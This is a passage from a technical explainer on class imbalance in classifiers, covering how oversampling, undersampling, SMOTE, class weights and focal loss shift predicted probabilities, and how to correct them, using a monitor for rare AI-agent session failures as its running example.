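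Oversampling discards no data, but it can still make a model's estimates less precise. When failures are repeated at random, some get more copies than others. In Wang's analysis, this raises the variance by at most 25%, which happens when each failure appears twice on average, and by almost nothing when each appears hundreds of times. Giving failures extra weight also reduces precision, because equal weights are the most efficient choice when the logistic model is correct. Ordinary formulas for standard errors are also wrong after oversampling, because they treat the 999,000 rows as independent failures when there are only 1,000.

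### Logistic regression and the intercept

With its intercept written as α, logistic regression has the form

log-odds = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Adding 6.9 to every session's log-odds is the same as adding 6.9 to the intercept, α. So if the model has the right form, balancing changes the intercept but not the other coefficients, apart from sampling error. For example, if each deleted file doubles the odds of failure in the company's real sessions, it also doubles them in the balanced data.

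Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, instead of following a whole population until a few fall ill. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can analyse such a sample as if they had followed a population, and still get the right odds ratios and standard errors. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, credit J. A. Anderson with discovering this first, in 1972, for features with a limited set of values, a restriction that Prentice and Pyke removed. Breslow and colleagues also confirm that the ordinary estimates of the coefficients are as precise as the data allow in large samples.

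The intercept, however, cannot be recovered from a case-control sample alone. A data set of 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless sessions is equally compatible with a base rate of 0.001 and one of 0.1. Undoing the shift therefore requires a base rate from another source.

### When the model has the wrong form

Real models are rarely exactly right, and then balancing can change the other coefficients too. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Half of the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease. Oatmeal protects most people but greatly raises the risk for those with a family history:

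| Group | Share of population | True probability | Probability after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No family history, no oatmeal | 45% | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| No family history, oatmeal | 45% | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| Family history, no oatmeal | 5% | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Family history, oatmeal | 5% | 0.37 | 0.94 |

A logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent the interaction, so it fits a single oatmeal coefficient regardless of family history. When the model is trained on the whole population, that coefficient is 1.4, which multiplies the predicted odds of disease by about 4. When it is trained on balanced data, the coefficient is −0.83, which cuts the odds by more than half. Resetting the intercept leaves the coefficient negative.

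Logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near 0.5 and changes in log-odds move them most. In the original population, only people with a family history have probabilities large enough to influence the fit much. After balancing, people without a family history influence it too, and there are nine times as many of them.

This isn't always bad for a monitor. Multiplying the odds by 999 moves a true probability of 0.001 to 0.5, so training concentrates on sessions near the base rate. If the escalation threshold is 0.002, decisions depend on those sessions, and the capacity argument for weighting applies again. But the coefficients no longer give the best overall fit to the company's real sessions, so resetting only the intercept is unlikely to fully calibrate the probabilities.

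Flexible models don't have to sacrifice as much accuracy on one group to fit another. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, trained models on 90,000 participants in a British health study to predict who smoked, then tested them on groups with a different mix of ages. Weighting the training data to match the new ages helped a linear model but made gradient boosting, a flexible ensemble of trees, worse. Gradient boosting already fitted both young and old people, so the weights only added variance.

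### The bias from having few failures

Rare events also distort logistic regression without any rebalancing. King and Zeng show that it tends to underestimate their probability in small samples. For a simplified model in which only the intercept is unknown, with n cases and an average event probability π̄, they approximate the bias in the intercept as

(π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)]

For rare events, the bias in the intercept is about −0.5 divided by the number of events. With 10 failures in 10,000 sessions, the intercept is 0.05 too low, which understates the odds by 5%. With 1,000 failures in a million sessions, the bias understates the odds by 0.05%.

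Balancing the classes is a poor way to remove this bias. The formula gives zero bias at π̄ = 0.5, but if the engineer keeps only 10 harmless sessions to match the 10 failures, the standard error of the log-odds rises from about 0.32 to 0.45 when the features are weak. This loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of removing a bias of 0.05.

King and Zeng instead estimate the bias and subtract it from the coefficients, which raises the intercept. They also average the predicted probability over the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients, which raises small probabilities further. But an uncorrected model's predictions already add up to the number of failures in the training data, so raising the intercept makes them add up to more. The correction therefore improves the intercept estimate but worsens mean calibration on the training data.

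### Forests that memorise repeated failures

A decision tree usually estimates the probability of failure as the share of failures in a leaf, the final group a case is sorted into. In a leaf with 20 failures and 980 harmless sessions, that share is 0.02. Repeating every failure 999 times raises it to 0.953, which matches the formula.

The trees in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, often keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class. Copying the failures then has much less effect. Suppose one harmless session has two failed commands, another has eight, and a failure has five. A tree that splits halfway between neighbouring cases will cut at 3.5 and 6.5 and predict failure in between, whether the data contain one copy of the failure or 999.

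Copying failures still affects a forest's predictions somewhat, because each tree normally trains on a bootstrap sample of the data. A single failure is missing from about 37% of these samples, but one with 999 copies is almost never missing. As a result, the share of trees that predict failure can rise from about 63% to nearly 100% near that failure, though it may hardly change further away.

Undersampling affects the same forest more strongly than copying does. If the engineer discards the harmless session with eight failed commands, the failure box covers everything above 3.5 failed commands. Two forests with the same nominal 999-fold rebalancing can therefore give very different probabilities. Limiting the depth of the trees or requiring larger leaves brings the effect of copying closer to the one the formula gives.

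### Fading weights in neural networks

Large neural networks can also fit their training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what class weights do in such networks. In one experiment they trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weight ratios ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

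The mathematics of log loss suggests why. If a network gives a failure log-odds of z, its loss is ln(1 + e^−z), which is close to e^−z when z is large. With a weight w, this becomes

w × e^−z = e^−(z − ln w)

A weight of 999 therefore pushes the log-odds of each failure up by 6.9. That is a large shift when the log-odds are around 5. But a network that classifies every training case correctly can keep lowering its loss by making all its log-odds more extreme, and when they reach 100 or 1,000, a difference of 6.9 hardly moves the boundary between the classes. Earlier work had proved that for linear models on separable data, the boundary eventually depends only on where the training cases are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally how the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

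Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored some of the effect of the class weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did too, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Discarding cases from one class, unlike weighting the classes, clearly changed the predictions even after long training.

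Another solution is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their influence in linear models if the loss falls polynomially instead of exponentially.

With a loss of 1/z², for example, a weight of 999 acts like dividing z by about 32, so its effect does not fade as z grows. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists another alternative, importance tempering, which also aims to improve the decision boundary in networks that fit all their training data.

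Despite these results, weights may still distort probabilities in practice. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of predicted paraphrases took more than 100 to settle. A monitor fine-tuned for the usual number of passes may therefore retain much of the shift caused by the weights. Byrd and Lipton measured which class the networks chose, not whether their probabilities were calibrated, and BERT is far smaller than current language models.

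An engineer who weights failures by 999 should therefore not assume that the network's odds are 999 times too high. If the effect of the weighting has faded completely and the network correctly gives a session a failure probability of 0.02, dividing the odds by 999 lowers it to about 0.00002, far below the escalation threshold.

### How SMOTE changes the failures themselves

SMOTE changes what failures look like as well as how many there are. If g₁(x) describes the failures after SMOTE has added its synthetic ones, full balancing shifts the log-odds by

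6.9 + ln[g₁(x)/f₁(x)]

The second term varies from session to session. It is positive where SMOTE places too many failures, typically between known ones, and negative where it places too few.

The distortion is easiest to calculate with only six failures. Each then has the other five as its neighbours, so SMOTE pairs them without regard to distance. A synthetic point placed a fraction λ of the way between two failures has (1 − λ)² + λ² times the variance of the real failures, and this multiplier averages two thirds. If the real failures follow a bell curve along some feature, full balancing multiplies the odds by about 1,250 at the centre of the curve but only about 210 at three standard deviations away. The most unusual failures get the smallest increase, so no single correction factor can restore the original probabilities.

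Neighbouring failures are closer together when the data contain more of them. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that the typical distance between a synthetic point and the real failure it starts from is of the order of (K/n)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours, n the number of failures and d the number of features. For 1,000 failures and the usual five neighbours, this is 0.07 with two features and 0.77 with twenty. SMOTE therefore nearly copies the original failures when there are few features, and the constant factor of 999 is a good approximation, but with many features the synthetic points can lie far from any real failure.

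Sakho and colleagues also proved that SMOTE places too few points near the edge of the region where failures occur. Using more neighbours gives more varied points but worsens this problem. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) recommends a single neighbour, because the synthetic points then approach the true distribution fastest. Sakho and colleagues prefer to let the number of neighbours grow with the data, so that SMOTE does more than make near-copies. For calibrated probabilities, matching the true distribution matters more than variety, which favours few neighbours or plain copies.

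In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) compare SMOTE with random oversampling, which adds plain copies of real failures. They split a classifier's excess error into the part that would remain with truly balanced data and the part due to the gap between the real failures and the distribution that generates the extra ones. In moderately high dimensions, the second part is larger for SMOTE than for random oversampling. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to SMOTE in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*. They prove a limit on how far the average loss on synthetic failures can differ from the loss on real ones. Because this limit applies to the average loss, it does not guarantee the right probability for an unusual session.

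### Focal loss

Focal loss is a popular alternative to class weights in neural networks. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (Tian, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) describes it as multiplying each case's log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With γ = 2, a harmless session with a predicted failure probability of 0.01 contributes only a ten-thousandth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model gets wrong.

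Focal loss is not a proper loss, so its minimum is not at the true probability. For a group with a share η of failures, the average loss is

−η(1 − p)^γ ln p − (1 − η)p^γ ln(1 − p)

Minimising this numerically for Monitor A's three groups with γ = 2 gives a different pattern from balancing:

| Group | True probability | After 1:1 balancing | With focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
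| Middle | 0.02 | 0.953 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.00022 | 0.183 | 0.044 |

Focal loss multiplies the odds by about 1.3 in the high group, 12 in the middle group and 205 in the low group. It pulls every probability towards 0.5, so a true probability of 0.98 becomes 0.81. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities in the table add up to about 47,000 failures in the million sessions. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds cannot correct this, though an engineer who knows γ can in principle recover the true probabilities from the predicted ones.

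### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment builds the ordinary odds shift into training without resampling or weighting anything. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Menon and colleagues for the method. "Logit" is another name for log-odds. During training, the engineer adds the log-odds of the base rate to the network's score s(x) before calculating the loss:

log-odds used in training = s(x) + ln[π/(1 − π)]

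With a base rate of 0.001, the added term is −6.9. Training on the unaltered data pushes the sum of s(x) and this term towards the true log-odds, so s(x) ends up 6.9 higher than the true log-odds. The network therefore gives probabilities for a balanced population if the term is removed after training, and for the real base rate if it is kept. A large constant offset affects log loss much as a weight does, so its effect on the boundary should also fade in a network that trains for long enough on data it can separate.

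Engineers can also apply the shift after ordinary training. Tian and colleagues multiply the odds by the prior ratio raised to a power λ. For a ratio of 999, λ = 1 gives the full shift and λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 32. The full shift is optimal for a model with perfect probabilities, but on imbalanced image data they got better results by tuning λ on validation data. They tuned it for classification performance, so the tuned value does not calibrate the probabilities.

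## Choosing whether to rebalance the training data

An engineer can often undo the shift in the odds, so miscalibration alone doesn't rule out rebalancing. A rebalanced model might rank sessions better or need much less compute to train, and either benefit could justify correcting its probabilities afterwards. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues similarly argue that rebalancing and then recalibrating is wasted effort if the ranking does not improve. In each comparison below, it therefore matters both how far the probabilities move and whether the ranking improves.

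### Logistic regression

The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every predicted log-odds, makes the predicted probabilities for new cases add up to the number of events that occurred. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average. The calibration slope is the multiplier that best fits the log-odds to the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

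In the ovarian tumour study, the base rate of 19.2% corresponds to log-odds of −1.44. Full balancing raises the log-odds of the training data to 0, so the calibration intercept should fall to about −1.44. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured intercepts between −1.32 (after SMOTE) and −1.50 (after undersampling), compared with 0.06 for logistic regression on the unaltered data. The test data contained only 140 malignant tumours, and the confidence intervals around −1.32 and −1.50 both include −1.44. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all versions of the training data.

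They also simulated 24 combinations of sample size, number of features and base rate, running each one 2,000 times. The predicted intercepts after balancing are −0.85 at a base rate of 30%, −2.20 at 10% and −4.60 at 1%. The median intercepts in the simulations were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few events and many features. In the worst case, undersampling 2,500 cases with a 1% base rate left about 25 events and 25 non-events to estimate 24 coefficients, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge.

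Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data brought the median back to between −0.07 and 0.03. It did not correct the slopes, which were too low after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling.

In logistic regression, balancing the training data mainly shifts the intercept, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Balancing can help or hurt more flexible models to a greater extent.

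### Forests, boosting and support vector machines

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. They trained six kinds of model: logistic regression, support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes), random forests, XGBoost, and two ensembles that undersample internally. Each model learned from the unaltered data and from four rebalanced versions. These are the median AUCs for four of the models at a base rate of 2%, with 8 features and 1,797 training cases, of which about 36 were events:

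| Model | Unaltered | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Rebalancing greatly improved the support vector machine, helped the forest, and made XGBoost worse. But the best rebalanced model only matched plain logistic regression on the unaltered data. An engineer whose support vector machine ranks badly could therefore try a different model before changing the data. The simulated features were normally distributed, which suits logistic regression, so it may do less well on real data.

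At a base rate of 20%, the four models in the table were well calibrated on unaltered data, and nearly every rebalanced model overstated risk. Forests trained on oversampled data were the exception, probably because deep trees barely respond to copied failures. But these forests also overstated risk when Carriero and colleagues trained the same models on real data from 976 intensive-care patients, 166 of whom died within 90 days, and tested them on 33,122 others. They don't explain the difference. Leaf size may be one reason, because they tuned the minimum between 1 and 10 cases, and forests with larger leaves respond more to the copies.

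They also report that recalibration often failed to repair the rebalanced models, but they tested only a weak form of it. They adjusted only the intercept, using the same validation data they then used to judge the result. This guarantees a calibration intercept of zero but cannot change the slope. At a base rate of 2%, oversampling left the support vector machine with a median slope of 0.14, so its log-odds were about seven times too spread out. A method that also estimates a slope might fix that. Even with the intercept adjustment alone, undersampled support vector machines and forests, and oversampled forests, sometimes slightly outperformed the same models without rebalancing in both ranking and calibration.

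### Results on clinical data

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested rebalancing on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published risk models to retrain their own models, changing only the class balance. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (indistinguishable from zero) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

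Their results also make it possible to check the predicted shift on real data with several kinds of model:

| Task and model | Base rate | Predicted intercept | Unaltered | Undersampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
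| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

Undersampling moved the intercept by roughly the predicted amount in all four tasks. Oversampling did so in three, but in the fourth it produced less than a third of the predicted shift. In that task, the Brier score rose from 0.034 on unaltered data to 0.155 after undersampling, but only to 0.037 after oversampling. Gradient boosting may have isolated the duplicated death records in small leaves, as a deep forest does. Applying the full correction to that oversampled model would push its probabilities far too low.

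One of the models labelled as trained on the original data appears to have been trained on balanced data. It predicts cardiovascular death, which occurred in about 3% of patients, yet its Brier score is 0.201. Predicting zero for everyone would score about 0.03. If the label is wrong, comparing this model with the rebalanced ones understates the damage done by rebalancing.

Rebalancing clearly raised the AUC in only one case. The task was to predict low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements in intensive care, with a base rate of 1.85%. Undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118 and the PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the share of events caught, and it depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Andersen and colleagues suggest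 that undersampling changed the splits in the trees. Ties may also have contributed, because when events are rare, many cases can get a score of exactly zero from every tree in a forest, which leaves the bottom of the ranking unsorted. Undersampling would then sort the bottom better but the top worse. A team that can review only the riskiest sessions would prefer the forest trained on unaltered data.

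Intharah and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison of 1,566 models built from four large health databases. It also found that random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and inflated the predicted risks. Half of its prediction tasks had more than 84 patients without the outcome for each patient with it, so the base rates were closer to those a monitor faces than the rates in most of this literature. Shifting the log-odds back by the known amount largely restored calibration. Oversampled forests were again the exception. They understated risk after this correction, as expected if copying had produced only part of the nominal shift.

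Few of these comparisons tested class weights, so they provide little evidence about them. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. A model that followed these weights exactly would report a true risk of 1 in 125 as 50%. According to the review, the suicide model's calibration curves show this effect.

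### Why SMOTE looks better by G-mean

If rebalancing does so little for the ranking, the many papers that report large gains need an explanation. Part of it is the choice of measure. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 data sets with six kinds of model, or 636 pairs in total:

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% (531 pairs) |
| F1 | 61.8% |
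| AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |
| Brier score | At most 26% (worse in 470 pairs) |

The G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of failures caught and the share of harmless cases cleared:

G-mean = √(share of failures caught × share of harmless cases cleared)

F1 combines the share of failures caught with precision. Both depend on the classifier's cut-off, usually 0.5, whereas AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how the classifier ranks cases.

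Monitors A and B rank the sessions identically, but their G-means at a cut-off of 0.5 are very different. Monitor A never gives a probability above 0.40, so it catches no failures and its G-mean is 0. Monitor B catches 780 of the 1,000 failures and clears 98.1% of the harmless sessions, for a G-mean of 0.87. A lower cut-off would give Monitor A the same G-mean.

Intharah and colleagues point out that, in a simple case, balancing the data moves the cut-off exactly to where the G-mean is highest. Suppose a score follows a bell curve in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless sessions and 2 for failures. The G-mean is highest at a score of 1, midway between the two means, where the monitor catches 84% of the failures and clears 84% of the harmless sessions. On balanced data, a score of 1 is equally common in both classes, so the probability of failure there is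 exactly 0.5. On the unaltered data, with a base rate of 0.001, the probability reaches 0.5 only at a score of about 4.45. At that cut-off, the monitor catches only 0.7% of the failures, and the G-mean is 0.08.

The G-mean also does not reflect how many false alarms the monitor raises for each failure it catches. At a score of 1, the monitor would catch 841 failures in the million sessions and raise about 158,000 false alarms. If there were ten times as many harmless sessions, it would raise ten times as many false alarms while catching the same number of failures, and the G-mean would not change.

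A fairer test compares SMOTE with tuning the cut-off without resampling. Intharah and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest G-mean on the training data. For random forests and gradient boosting, this gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUC of either model, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE on every measure. They separately tested a tabular foundation model, which is trained in advance on millions of synthetic data sets and labels a new table in a single pass. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

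Few papers on new resampling methods compare them with moving the decision threshold or weighting the classes. Of 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, 41 report the G-mean, but only three include a moved threshold and only one includes ordinary class weights. Of the 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that it is the best overall. The exception is the study that includes class weights, which is also the only one with a preregistered protocol.

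The same confusion affects applied work. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* (2024), models trained without oversampling had about the same AUC as models trained with random oversampling. The researchers still dropped the models trained without oversampling as not useful because those models classified almost every patient as a non-case, a problem that a lower threshold might have fixed.

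### What speaks for rebalancing

Moving the cut-off cannot explain every gain from resampling, because some models also rank cases better. Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, ran a benchmark that, according to Intharah and colleagues, covered 85 oversampling methods, 104 data sets and four kinds of model. Average AUC, which measures ranking, was higher with SMOTE than without resampling for all four kinds of model. It rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees.

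One possible reason balancing helps single trees is that their scores are coarse. All cases in a leaf share a score, and when failures are rare, a pruned tree may have so few leaves that most cases are tied. Balancing makes further splits worthwhile, and the extra leaves let the tree rank cases more finely. Support vector machines don't minimise a proper loss, and when there are few failures, misclassifying almost all of them may add little to the loss. Stronger models are less affected by either problem. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2022 preprint by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, who found that balancing helped weak models but not strong ones. Kovács's benchmark included no strong ensemble and no class weights, so it cannot show whether balancing would help gradient boosting, or whether weights would have helped the weaker models just as much.

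Rebalancing may also help stronger models. In a smaller rerun by Intharah and colleagues, covering 30 groups of related data sets, SMOTE raised the PR-AUC of gradient boosting by more than 0.01 in ten groups and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. They estimated a 0.43 probability that SMOTE improves PR-AUC by more than 0.01, which is too high to dismiss. Sakho and colleagues found that leaving the data alone was competitive on most of their 13 data sets, but one of their modified versions of SMOTE gave promising results when they artificially made the rare class even rarer.

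Reducing computation is a stronger reason to rebalance when a company has a very large log. A billion sessions with a base rate of 0.001 contain a million failures. Keeping all of these and 25 random harmless sessions per failure leaves 26 million sessions, or 2.6% of the log. By Wang's formula, the variance of a logistic regression's coefficients rises by only about 4% when the features are weak. Training takes a small fraction of the time, and the engineer can use the time saved to try more features or a larger model, which may improve the ranking more than the discarded sessions would have. To avoid losing rare kinds of harmless session, such as the mass deletions, the engineer can sample them at a higher rate and record that rate.

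Neural networks have an additional problem because they learn from small batches of cases. With a base rate of 0.001, about 77% of random batches of 256 sessions contain no failure. Each of these batches lowers the predicted probabilities, and an occasional batch with a failure raises them sharply. These updates are right on average but noisy, so training can be slow or unstable. Larger batches are one solution if memory allows, since fewer than 2% of batches of 4,096 sessions contain no failure.

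Another solution is to put a fixed number of failures in every batch and use weights to cancel the effect on the probabilities. Suppose each batch has 16 failures and 240 harmless sessions, so failures make up 6.25% of the batch instead of 0.1% as in the original data. The engineer gives each failure a weight of 0.1/6.25 = 0.016 and each harmless session a weight of 99.9/93.75 = 1.066. The average loss and the target probability are then the same as on the original data. Without these weights, the target odds of failure would be about 67 times too high.

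For networks that learn their own features, another option is to rebalance only the last stage of training. Intharah and colleagues describe image-recognition work in which researchers trained the network on data with the natural class frequencies to learn the features, then retrained only the final classifier on balanced samples. The researchers report that this worked better than balancing from the start. The resulting probabilities still need correction, and another study that Intharah and colleagues cite found that networks trained on imbalanced images remained overconfident even after this two-stage training.

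### Avoidable mistakes when resampling

Some harm comes from resampling before dividing the data into training and test sets. If an engineer oversamples first, copies of the same failure can end up in both sets, and SMOTE can build training points from test failures. A model can then score well on the test by memorising. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 applications and found that 46 had resampled the whole data set before splitting it. They also describe a review of research on preterm birth in which the near-perfect scores of more than 20 studies fell sharply once the reviewers split the data first.

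Resampling the test data is a separate mistake, which 46 of the applications also made. Monitor A's high and middle groups contain 78% of the failures and 1.9% of the harmless sessions. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, about 98% of the escalated sessions would be failures, compared with 3.9% in the company's real sessions. Assessing calibration might have exposed the problem, but only two of the 110 applications did so.

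SMOTE can also place its synthetic failures among harmless sessions. Intharah and colleagues describe how to check for this by hiding some of the harmless cases, running SMOTE on the rest, and counting the synthetic points whose nearest real neighbour is a hidden case. If there are many such points, the synthetic failures resemble ordinary behaviour, and a model trained on them will learn to flag that behaviour.

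Synthetic failures generated by SMOTE do not protect the privacy of the real ones. Each synthetic point lies on a line between two real failures, so an attacker who has only the synthetic data can look for real failures where several of these lines meet. Intharah and colleagues report that such an attack recovered 85% of the real rare records on average, with no false matches. A company that shares SMOTE data from agent sessions should assume it is also sharing the original sessions' features.

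### Applying the evidence to a monitor

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables with a fixed set of features, and most of the data sets have base rates above 1%. The lowest base rate was 1% in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, 2% in Carriero and colleagues' and 1.9% in Andersen and colleagues' data. A monitor for agent sessions may instead be a language model that reads transcripts to find failures ten times rarer than 1%. The results on calibration should carry over to rarer failures at least as strongly when the rebalancing takes full effect, because the shift grows from 4.6 at a base rate of 1% to 6.9 at 0.1%. The results on ranking are less certain to carry over, because they depend on the kind of model and on how many failures it can learn from. A million sessions with 1,000 failures give a model many more examples of failure than 1,797 sessions with 36. SMOTE has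 no direct equivalent for transcripts, because there is no text halfway between two sessions, although an engineer could interpolate between the numerical representations that a network computes from them.

An engineer with a large log can test the options at the base rate that matters by thinning out the failures in the training data. Wainer and Franceschinell (2018), in *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies*, similarly sampled 82 real data sets to reach base rates of 5%, 3%, 1% and 0.1%. The engineer should include a model trained on unaltered data, correct every model's probabilities, and then compare the models on untouched sessions, using the escalation threshold derived from costs. Net benefit is a suitable measure, and choosing it beforehand prevents the engineer from picking whichever measure favours the more elaborate method.

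The company in the running example could reasonably start by training on all million sessions without rebalancing. If that takes too long, the engineer can keep every failure and a random 25,000 of the harmless sessions. Sampling harmless sessions at this 2.5% rate multiplies the odds of failure by about 40, which is easy to reverse if the engineer records the rate. Class weights and synthetic failures affect the probabilities less predictably, so they are worth using only if tests show an advantage.

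| Choice | When to use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | By default, if the data fit the computing budget and the model trains on a proper loss such as log loss | A threshold based on costs; for neural networks, batches that contain enough failures |
| Weight the classes | A small model, tree or support vector machine ranks held-out sessions better with weights | A record of the weights, and a check of how far the probabilities really moved |
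| Undersample and record the rates | There are too many harmless sessions to train on | Every failure, preferably at least 10 harmless sessions for each, and higher sampling rates for rare harmless types |
| Synthesise failures | A weak model with numerical features gains more from it than from the other three choices | Splitting the data first, recalibrating on real sessions, and protecting the synthetic data like the originals |

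## Correcting probabilities from the known sampling rates

Discarding harmless sessions at random multiplies every session's odds of failure by the same number, so dividing by that number restores them. The engineer needs to record one figure while preparing the training data, the share β of harmless cases kept. If the trained model gives a session the score s, its corrected odds are βs/(1 − s), and its corrected probability is

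p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) traces this formula to a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, but Elkan had already published an equivalent version that uses the two base rates instead of β.

With full balancing, β is 1/999. A score of 0.9 then means a 0.9% chance of failure, 0.99 means 9%, and 0.999 means 50%. The escalation threshold of 0.002 corresponds to a score of 0.667. A team that only needs this threshold can apply a cutoff of 0.667 to the uncorrected scores, which escalates the same sessions. It needs the corrected probabilities to forecast the number of failures or to give each agent its own threshold.

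The formula restores the base rate of the log the engineer sampled from. If failures have since become more or less common, the probabilities need another adjustment.

### Class weights, intercepts and combined methods

For class weights, let w be the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a harmless case. The corrected probability is

p = s / [s + w(1 − s)]

The "balanced" weights of 500 and 0.5005 give w = 999 and the same results as β = 1/999. For random oversampling, w is the average number of copies of each failure.

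On the log-odds scale, both corrections amount to adding a constant, ln β or −ln w, which is −6.9 here. In logistic regression, the engineer can add it to the intercept once and then use the model as usual. An engineer who knows only the base rates can calculate the constant as

ln[π/(1 − π)] − ln[τ/(1 − τ)]

where π is the base rate in the original log and τ the share of failures in the training data.

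When an engineer combines methods, their correction factors multiply. Suppose the company keeps 25 harmless sessions per failure, which raises the odds about 40-fold, and then trains with balanced class weights, which raise them another 25-fold. The total factor is 999 again. Undoing only the sampling would leave the odds 25 times too high.

If the sampling rate depends on the type of session, so does the correction. Suppose the engineer keeps every harmless session with mass deletion and 1 in 40 of the other harmless sessions, and the model can tell the two types apart. A score of 0.17 then stays at 0.17 for a session with mass deletion but becomes 0.005 for any other session. Unlike a single β, several values of β can change the ranking, so the team should correct the scores before ranking the sessions.

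### How well the correction works

Probabl's *Handling prevalence shift in imbalanced classification problems* tests the formula on simulated data with known true probabilities. About 0.35% of the 3 million cases were positive. The training and test data came from a sample with all the positives and three random negatives for each one, so the correction to the intercept was about −4.56. On another 3 million cases, logistic regression had a log loss of 0.268 before the correction and 0.0224 afterwards, matching the loss of the true probabilities to four decimal places. The AUC stayed at 0.728.

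Probabl then made the relationship between features and outcome non-linear and trained gradient-boosted trees. Applying the formula to the trees' predicted probabilities reduced log loss from 0.263 to 0.0244, compared with 0.0242 for the true probabilities.

Giving each remaining harmless case a larger weight during training can also cancel the effect of the sampling. For logistic regression, this worked as well as correcting the scores afterwards. But the boosted trees had a log loss of 0.0352, worse than the 0.0262 of a corrected logistic regression that could barely rank the cases. Probabl suspects a bug in how scikit-learn handles the weights. Correcting the scores afterwards was safer in this test.

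Piccininni and colleagues use a plug-in estimator for the correction, replacing the unknown resampled probability in the exact formula with the model's estimate. In their simulations and the stroke-trial data, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

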